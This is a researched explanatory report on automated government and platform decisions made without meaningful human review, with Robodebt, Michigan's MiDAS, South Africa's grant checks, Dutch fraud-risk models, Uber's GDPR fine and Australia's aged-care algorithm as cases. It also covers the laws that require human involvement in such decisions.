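Robodebt still made the comparison but without most of the inquiry. The government approved it in the 2015 budget, initially to deal with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. The software notified recipients that they had to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, didn't explain it, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software averaged that figure over the period and raised a debt if the result implied an overpayment. No officer had to read the file or contact the employer. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of cases its officers had once reviewed in a year.

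### How averaging created debts

Australian law sets each fortnight's benefit by what the person actually earned in that fortnight, because the purpose is to support people while they are earning little. Robodebt used an average instead:

assumed income per fortnight = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, earning nothing. Their annual earnings are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. They truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefit, but the software treats them as having earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights.

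How large the false debt becomes depends on the benefit rules. To keep the numbers simple, imagine a benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The supposed overpayment is then:

0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400 a fortnight

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$5,200, and the 10% penalty that Robodebt could add brings it to A$5,720. The person owes nothing.

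The same annual income could also belong to someone who really was overpaid. Here are three people under these invented rules, each of whom earned A$26,000 in the year, spent 13 fortnights on benefit and reported no earnings during that time:

| When the person worked | True overpayment | Overpayment by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 a fortnight, only while off benefit | A$0 | A$5,200 |
| A$1,000 a fortnight, all year | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |
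| A$2,000 a fortnight, only while on benefit | A$7,800 | A$5,200 |

Averaging gives the correct result only for the second person. Payslips would distinguish all three, so the ground truth was available, and the older process had obtained it.

The real software was a little less crude than this, because it often averaged income over the employment dates the employer had given and had some rules for unusual circumstances. But employers could give the whole financial year as the employment period, even for someone who had worked for two months. Compliance officers had also used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that it matched what they earned.

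Removing employees from the process explains at most part of this. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which employees did the processing but still used the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond. An employee following that rule would bill the first person in the table just as the software did.

### Making the recipient disprove the debt

Robodebt required recipients to find evidence that they had not been overpaid, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, whereas previously the department had to find evidence that they had. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring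 urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand these records itself.

Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and managers told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. The department sent many letters to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases.

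Replying could make things worse. Some people logged in, saw the correct employer and annual total, and confirmed them. Nobody had warned them that the software would then spread the total over fortnights in which they hadn't worked. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those the online system had dealt with. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members correctly set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. The department treated each of these decisions as an exception, fixing the individual case and continuing to use averaging for everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with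 0.05% of the unlawful debts.

### The law and the settlements

Officials had known about the legal problem from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and falsely said that how the government assessed income would not change.

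After newspapers reported many wrong debts in early 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, they also handed over the 2014 warning, but falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed to address it. He reported that the system's rules accurately captured the legal requirements, and ministers cited his report against their critics. In August 2018 outside solicitors sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it.

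Two recipients forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful by going to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General for advice, who concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. In the second case, Amato, the government settled, and the court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and Holmes later called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal".

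In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel the debts. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Holmes's overview puts the total value of the debts written off at A$1.751 billion. That figure probably includes the refunds, because Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, said at a press conference that A$1.7 billion had been either written off or refunded.

Compensation took much longer. In June 2021, the court approved a settlement of A$112 million in the first class action. The settlement covered legal costs and interest on the money people had paid, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. More than half of those compensated received under A$300 and a quarter under A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

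SBS reports that the royal commission then uncovered information that the 2021 settlement had not taken into account. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Legal costs of A$13.5 million and up to A$60 million for administration bring the total to up to A$548.5 million. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average payment would be A$3,800. The lawyers expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

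Holding individuals to account has been less successful. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. Morrison had authorised the scheme's development as minister and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption commission referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions from its investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial.

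The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for automated decisions, plain-language explanations, publication of the business rules and algorithms, and a body to audit such systems. It did not ask for an official to check every decision before it takes effect. I think that's defensible, given that the 2015 version of the scheme was manual. But publishing the rule would not have helped someone whose letter went to an old address.

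### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency automated findings of fraud, which are harder to make than findings of overpayment because fraud also requires intent to deceive. A mismatch between two records is weak evidence of that intent. The agency launched its system, MiDAS, in October 2013, and by 2015 it had wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud, according to the University of Michigan Ford School (2024). Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions and that the agency had automatically added large fines.

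The agency eventually audited some of these findings. According to Boing Boing (2016), 93% of the fraud accusations the agency reviewed were false, more than 20,000 in all, and another 30,000 were still waiting for an audit. Earlier that year, the state auditor had found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency's audit is better evidence, because innocent people are probably more likely to appeal. Neither figure necessarily applies to the unreviewed accusations.

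Those appeals also left out people who never had a fair chance to file one. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to properly notify people it accused, so they missed the deadline to appeal. Some learned of the accusation long after that deadline, while the state was taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants were entitled to compensation, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million. The settlement covered only people whose money the state first took on or after a cutoff date, according to Michigan Public (2022). A judge gave it final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the first claimants sued.

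Michigan had by then brought staff back into the process, which created a backlog of investigations. From 2020 to 2022 the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed nearly all of them after a manual review, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. But in December 2022 it still had about 800,000 fraud investigations open, and it had paid no benefits in nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may well have been fraudulent, since criminals targeted unemployment programmes heavily during the pandemic, but any honest claimants among them had to wait for their money while the investigation stayed open.

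### Reading bank deposits in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, roughly US$20, to about 8 million people with little or no income. Applications are online only. Software checks each applicant's bank account and treats money coming in as a sign that they have means of their own.

*Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026), a Daily Maverick opinion article about the litigation, gives the example of an unemployed person whose relatives send money for an aunt's funeral. The money is spent on the funeral, but the check detects a deposit and the agency rejects the application without asking what it was for. The deposit could also be a loan, a payout from a savings club, or money held for a neighbour with no bank account. The software can correctly detect a R2,000 deposit and still wrongly treat it as money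 the applicant had to live on. Similarly, the software in the Google case correctly recognised a naked child but misinterpreted the reason for the photograph.

On 23 January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court in Pretoria found several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional. It ordered the government to allow applications in person, increase the grant over time and raise the income threshold with the cost of living. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether people who could not afford a mobile phone should have to apply online. The court reserved judgment. The Department of Social Development has since told Parliament that it cannot finalise its plans for a permanent income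 support policy until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants told the court that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33% and that the agency rejected 99% of appeals. Both figures come from one side of the case. If wrongful exclusion is nearly as common as the applicants claim, far more than 1% of appeals should succeed under a working process, though the rejection rate alone could also mean that nearly all the first decisions were correct. Repeating the same check on the same bank data would produce a high rejection rate even if many exclusions were wrong, because it cannot reveal the explanation that was missing the first time.

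### When a score chooses whom staff examine

Dutch parents pay for daycare and claim part of the cost back from the tax authority. The authority used a risk model to flag applications likely to contain errors, and a civil servant then had to review each flagged application by hand. The software did not issue the debts itself, so in principle this was much safer than Robodebt.

The Dutch tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of claiming too much in benefits and ordered them to repay sums that sometimes reached six figures, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*. Most of the parents came from immigrant backgrounds. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in 2021, and the data protection agency later fined the tax authority.

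The system gave reviewers no information about why it had scored an application as high risk, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that one factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. If officials had seen that factor, they might have discounted the flag or complained about the model. Instead, they saw only "high risk" and had to search the file for the cause, and a childcare claim covering several years will often contain some mistake.

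What staff found could also reinforce the model's bias. Amnesty describes a model that learned from experience and flagged non-Dutch applicants more and more. An invented example shows one way this can happen. There are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch families, with errors in 10% of the claims in each group. If staff examine 100 of the Dutch families and 400 of the non-Dutch families, they will find about 10 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. Even if they assess every file correctly, a model trained on records that count every unexamined family as error-free will rate non-Dutch families as four times as risky.

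Flags could lead to financial ruin because the tax authority treated suspicion as close to proof, and its officials had discretion only in name. The authority punished families on a mere suspicion of fraud based on the risk indicators, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022).

From 2021 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications that needed investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reports that the city believed it could break with a decade of discriminatory systems. The city consulted outsiders and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 pieces of information, none of them sensitive characteristics such as nationality, and an employee checked the applications it flagged. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register,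 the model was trained on historical data to find patterns associated with applications that had required further investigation. Past investigations are again a proxy, and because staff chose which applications to investigate, the data could carry their prejudices into the model.

The first version of Smart Check was biased in testing. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a less reliable source than the others, says that it unfairly targeted migrants and men. The city reweighted the training data, making some records count for more so that the model would treat groups more evenly. This reduced the bias in old data. In a pilot on live applications, however, some bias remained, now including bias against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which republished an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT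 Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The Fund's longer version also reports that the city had concluded that Smart Check was not effective.

In Amsterdam, a flag only led to a check, so staff could limit the effect of a false flag on an applicant. But an employee who correctly clears ten women in a week can't tell from those files whether the model is flagging too many women. Someone has to compare the flags across all applicants, as the city did in its pilot. That comparison was more useful than the individual reviews in deciding whether to keep the model, and the city made it before relying on the system. Dutch officials have not settled whether to use data-driven fraud profiling at all. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

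### Did automation save money?

Governments gave sensible-sounding reasons for these systems. They had more cases than their staff could handle, wanted to spend less and believed fraud was costing them a lot.

At 20,000 files a year, Australian compliance officers would have needed 43 years to review 866,857 discrepancies. But they had already been reviewing the largest ones each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. The rest were worth less on average, so paying someone to investigate each of them might well have cost more than it recovered. The scheme could therefore produce its forecast savings only if most cases avoided contact with staff, and so skipped the checks that would have shown which debts were false.

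The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. The royal commission estimated actual savings of A$406 million and costs of A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, which offset part of its saving on labour. The 2026 settlement adds up to A$548.5 million, which brings the net loss to more than A$1.1 billion. The New Daily's higher figure of more than A$2.4 billion appears to include the refunded and cancelled debts, which the government was never entitled to collect.

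Fraud is the weakest reason in the Australian case. Holmes wrote that, on the evidence before her, fraud in the welfare system was minuscule. Someone who misreports irregular shifts can be overpaid without being dishonest, and the older reviews already dealt with the biggest cases.

South Africa's Treasury says that increasing the grant or widening eligibility would cost between R70.6 billion and R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury*. Paying R370 a month to 8 million people, by comparison, costs about R35.5 billion a year. The Treasury's estimates are a serious objection to a larger grant, but they don't cover the cost of letting a rejected applicant explain a deposit. The state also saves R4,440 a year for each eligible person the bank check wrongly rejects. If a budget counts that money as a saving, the check will look better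 the more eligible people it rejects.

Boing Boing reports that Michigan's MiDAS system cost about US$50 million, and that the fines from its false accusations went into a fund that the legislature then used to balance the state budget. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later set aside US$20 million for the settlement and awarded a US$78 million contract to replace the system.

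## Uber's driver deactivations and the legal right to human involvement

Uber drivers can lose their income as abruptly as the benefit claimants in Australia and Michigan did. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since 2018 limited when software alone can make decisions with such serious effects. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for breaking this rule. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States.

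### What the Dutch authority found

Uber used software to automatically suspend drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and to permanently remove drivers whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case covers 2018 to 2022. Suspected fraud included taking an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the decisions.

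The case began in France, where a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained in 2020 on behalf of 171 drivers. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million over the information given to drivers and €290 million over data transfers to the United States. The trade publication PPC Land puts the latest fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

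Uber disputes the size of the fine and some of the facts. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that a person reviewed those cases before any permanent removal. It also told Reuters that it had never automated permanent removals, which contradicts the finding on low ratings. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports that Uber says it "no longer" removes drivers permanently by software alone. That would imply that it once did, though the wording may only be a loose paraphrase. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* points out that an appeal would test this disagreement.

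According to Key4biz's *Uber multata per quasi un miliardo di dollari in Olanda*, the company also says the investigation concerned policies it abandoned years ago. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. That may affect the size of the fine, but it doesn't refute the finding about 2018 to 2022.

Uber also argues that few drivers were affected, since it removed 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine would be about €6.5 million for each of them. But that count covers only one year and one ground for removal. It leaves out drivers whom the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, and nobody has published how many there were.

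Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had issued a final ruling. Courts often reduce or annul large GDPR fines on appeal. An analysis from May 2026, cited by PPC Land, found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced by then had been annulled or was being contested. The drivers get nothing from the fine, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

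### From a detour to an accusation of fraud

Detecting a detour is a perception task. The software compares the car's recorded positions with the available roads and might find that a driver covered nine kilometres on a trip that needed six, which anyone with the map can check.

The recorded positions may not show whether the detour was unnecessary. The police may have closed a road, or the passenger may have asked to stop at a cash machine. Fraud also requires intent, and Michigan's automated accusations were weak on this point too. Even when the intent is clear, someone has to decide whether the driver deserves a warning, a deduction from the fare or the loss of their income. These are judgement tasks, and the software performed all of them at once when it suspended the account.

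A shared account raises the same problem. Suppose two phones in different cities log in to one driver's account within minutes. The logins are recorded, but the second phone could belong to a friend who is driving illegally, someone who stole the password, or a relative at home who opened the app to check the week's earnings.

In both examples the driver or the passenger knows the missing facts, so a reviewer has to ask for them.

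Low ratings are different, because there is no hidden event to discover. The average is correct arithmetic, but it is a proxy for how well somebody drives, and it moves by chance. Imagine a platform that suspends anyone whose last 100 ratings average below 4.60 stars, and suppose that single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. The typical chance error in the average is then:

0.8 ÷ √100 = 0.08 stars

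A driver whose long-run average would be 4.65 falls below the cutoff about 27% of the time. With 500 ratings, this happens about 8% of the time. Uber reserved permanent removal for persistently low ratings, which reduces errors due to chance. Collecting more ratings does not help a driver whose ratings are low because passengers mark them down for an accent, or because they mostly work late on Saturday nights. A reviewer could read the comments and compare the driver with others who work the same hours.

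The best argument for letting software suspend drivers before a person reviews the case is urgency. If a stranger may be driving on a stolen account, an hour's delay could put a passenger in danger. A suspected detour costs the passenger a few euros, which the platform can refund, so there is little harm in leaving the account open until someone has reviewed the case.

### What Article 22 restricts

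According to the Dutch authority, Uber violated Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. Applying the article involves four steps.

1. **The effect.** Article 22 covers decisions with legal effects or effects that are similarly significant. The National Law Review gives loss of income, refusal of credit and rejection of a job application as examples. Choosing which advertisement somebody sees would not usually qualify.
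2. **The automation.** The decision must rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. If a person takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply.
3. **The exceptions.** An organisation may still let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.
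4. **The safeguards.** Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision, as the law firm Ropes & Gray sets out. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Separate articles require organisations that make solely automated decisions to tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic behind those decisions.

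The EU Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right, so a decision can be unlawful even if the person never objects. A calculation as simple as Robodebt's division by 26 would have counted as automated processing, but a government with a parliamentary majority could try to use the second exception by passing a law to authorise it.

The exceptions also change when a person has to be involved. Monique Verdier, the deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said that Uber's decisions should have been "looked at first by a human being". That applies when there is no exception. When there is one, the software may block the account immediately, and a person need only be available afterwards. The second lesson that the British law firm Mills & Reeve draws in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) is to keep a human available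 to step in when people feel that the automation has treated them unfairly. For a company without an exception, this advice falls short of the prior human review that Verdier described.

### When a reviewer is only a symbol

The question of human involvement was easy for the Dutch authority, which found none. Dutch courts had already faced a harder case. Several drivers sued in Amsterdam after Uber permanently withdrew their access for alleged fraud, and Uber replied that its employees had made those decisions. The 2026 fine does not cover permanent removals for fraud, so the fine and the lawsuit concern different parts of Uber's process.

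Uber told the district court that its software only produced a fraud signal. A specialised team of trained staff then investigated the facts, it said, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, the court accepted this as meaningful human intervention in 2021. The procedure is strong as described, but Dutch civil courts treat a party's statement as established if the other side does not adequately dispute it, a rule mentioned in a discussion of the judgment on the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021). The drivers had never met the team, so they could hardly dispute how it worked.

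On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite decision. According to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" argument and found the reviews merely symbolic. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court did accept that a human had been genuinely involved in the case of one driver, who had had a personal interview with Uber.

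Whether an employee interviewed the driver is a sensible test of real human review, because an interview gave Uber's employee a chance to learn something the software did not have. The test is imperfect, since an employee can listen to a driver and still follow the software's flag, and a careful reader of the file may spot an error without speaking to anyone. Records of how often the team had cleared flagged drivers, and why, would also have been useful evidence.

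The court also ordered Uber to explain the decisions, including which factors it had considered and how much weight they carried. The court held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information the drivers needed. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied for two of the drivers. Uber had to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to the drivers' union, the ADCU.

The same appeal court ruled that day on Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Ola's drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how it allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. None of these closes an account, but drivers also lose income when the software offers them fewer or worse journeys. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reported that the court found largely for the drivers in both cases. The court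 ordered Ola to explain the score and the profile.

Article 22 restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) noted that scholars disagreed about whether the right to information about an algorithm's logic covers every automated decision or only those under Article 22. On the narrower reading, a company that adds a human reviewer escapes both the restriction and the duty to explain. Companies would then have a strong reason to employ reviewers who change nothing, and the people affected would lack the information needed to prove it.

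### Scores that another company acts on

A person can also remain in the process with little to do if one company calculates a score and an employee of a second company signs the decision. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, the company described its method in general terms, kept the details secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant would have no protection, because the lender's human decision-maker could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have made no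 decision.

The German court that referred the case said that a low score almost always led to refusal. What the lender's employees do in practice therefore matters more than what their job descriptions allow. It remains unclear how often they must depart from the score before they no longer rely on it "strongly". A lender that rejects 95% of low scorers might be deferring to the score, or it might have examined each file and agreed.

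Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* connects the Dutch fine to the SCHUFA judgment and reports the authority's view that a review must be effective and able to change the outcome. The connection is fairly loose, since Uber both ran the software and closed the accounts. If the authority is right that nobody reviewed the decisions, it did not need SCHUFA to reach its result. The judgment would matter more if Uber showed on appeal that employees had been involved.

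A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells credit assessments, had rated her a poor risk by automated means. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that the operator would have accepted her if she had lived at the same address for two more years. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough.

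A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This kind of explanation helps the reviewer as much as the customer, as the unexplained flags in the Dutch childcare case showed.

Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 more often. PPC Land lists an Austrian decision in September 2025 against automated credit scoring, a German ruling in November 2025 that ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and a Berlin judgment in August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

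### Other ways to require a human

Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a person is genuinely involved in the decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is written for cases where a person will be involved and needs the means to do the job. Article 14 covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, performance evaluation and dismissal, even where a human formally makes the final decision.

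Companies that build these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate, so the rule may be weakest in cases like the one that put Angela Lipps in jail.

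The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for employment and the Act's other listed high-risk uses. They also apply only to AI. A rule that suspends every driver below a fixed rating may be too simple to count as AI, but its simplicity makes no difference under the GDPR.

A separate EU directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and lets the worker ask for a written explanation and a review. It has no exception for contracts or consent. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to put it into their own law.

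In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. At present, an organisation that relies on the contract exception has to show that deciding by software alone is necessary, and a critic can object that an employee could have made the decision. Under the proposal, an organisation could use the exception even if a human could have decided instead. People would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under this text. That seems right for the first suspension, because Uber could have argued that the contract required it, but Uber would still have had to inform its drivers and offer them a review.

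Britain has already moved in this direction with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone on the basis of their "legitimate interests", a much wider ground than contract, law or consent. In return, they must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain a human review. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so British courts will face the question that divided the two Amsterdam courts. Mills & Reeve does not think the change would have made Uber's process legal in Britain.

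In the United States, the rules vary by state. A California law of September 2026 deals with firing decisions made by AI alone. The state's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover a wider range of decisions and define human involvement unusually precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business must treat the software as having replaced the human. It must then usually let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

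Colorado's 2024 AI act covered any system that was a substantial factor in a decision, even if a person made the final choice. Someone the decision went against could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review "if technically feasible". Legislators postponed the act to June 2026 while they considered changing it, so the original text is an example of how such a law can be designed and may not match current Colorado law.

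| Rule | Who reviews | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, no exception | A person who takes a real part in the decision | Before it takes effect | To change the outcome |
| GDPR Article 22, contract or consent | Someone acting for the organisation | Afterwards, if the person asks | To reconsider the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Trained people whom the user of the system appoints | While the system is in use | To disregard, reverse or stop it |
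| EU platform work directive | A human at the platform | Before a suspension or removal, and again on request | To make the decision, then to correct it |
| UK Act of 2025 | Someone acting for the organisation | Afterwards, if the person asks | To reconsider the decision |
| California privacy regulations | A person able to interpret the output | Before the decision, or on appeal | To change or overturn it |
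| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | A human, if technically feasible | On appeal against an adverse decision | Not specified |

Reviewing every case in advance is expensive, and it leads to two employees approving flags all day without speaking to a driver. It may not work even with better staffing. The researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Reviewing on request concentrates effort on disputed cases, and the driver supplies the missing facts. But it helps only drivers who know the right exists, and a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for a human.

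## Care assessments and medical cover where staff could not or did not overrule

The test in Article 22 is whether a person takes a real part in the decision. It is hard to say that anyone does in Australian home care, where a trained assessor interviews each older person but can't change the level of funding that software then sets. At some American health insurers, doctors can reject the software's recommendations, but they have signed about one denial a second.

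### How Australia sets funding for home care

Since November 2025, older Australians who want government-funded help at home have had to be assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool. An assessor records the person's health, mobility and circumstances. One algorithm then sets a funding classification and another sets the person's priority for the main programme, Support at Home, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The programme's eight levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A classification one level too low can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to an expert critique, Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

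The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, describe three layers in the classification:

1. what the person can and cannot do for themselves;
2. how well their needs are already being met;
3. "compounding factors" that make their care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities.

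The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but omit the third, the regression equations that give each factor a numerical weight. In an internal email of October 2025, an official argued that the algorithm was not a black box because independent experts could examine it. But the department did not publish information about the algorithm until 6 October 2026, almost a year after the tool became mandatory, and it is still unclear whether outsiders can use that information to reproduce a result.

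Deciding how much help somebody needs is a judgement task. Two competent nurses can disagree about whether a man who can shower alone, but slowly and at risk of falling, should have a carer to help him. The critique says the best way to build a tool for this task is to record what care people at different levels of need received and whether it kept them well. It found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support each person would need, so the algorithm's proxy for need is expert opinion.

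The critique also warns that errors compound because the tool combines 11 clinical questionnaires, each with its own error rate. This is probably too pessimistic as a general claim, since unrelated errors partly cancel out, but errors with a shared cause do not. For example, someone who plays down every difficulty out of pride will look too healthy on all the questionnaires they answer.

The department defends the algorithm by citing data from over 22,000 assessments, which it collected in a three-month trial in 2023. It had hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding, and that whether the system could replace a human decision-maker was outside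 the review's scope. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, had completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for them. That is a small sample for setting weights.

### The override that assessors may not use

The software still has an override function, which prompts the assessor for a reason. Under the October 2025 edition of the assessment manual, assessors could use it only to recommend a place in a residential home or short-term help such as end-of-life care. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessors not to use it to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. Its officials interpreted the rules to mean that even the delegates who formally make the decision could not choose a different classification.

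The department also said it would monitor overrides as part of managing its contracts with assessment organisations, though it promised to start with a "supportive and educational approach". Those five-year contracts are worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*. An assessor who overrode the result could therefore cause trouble for her employer as well as herself.

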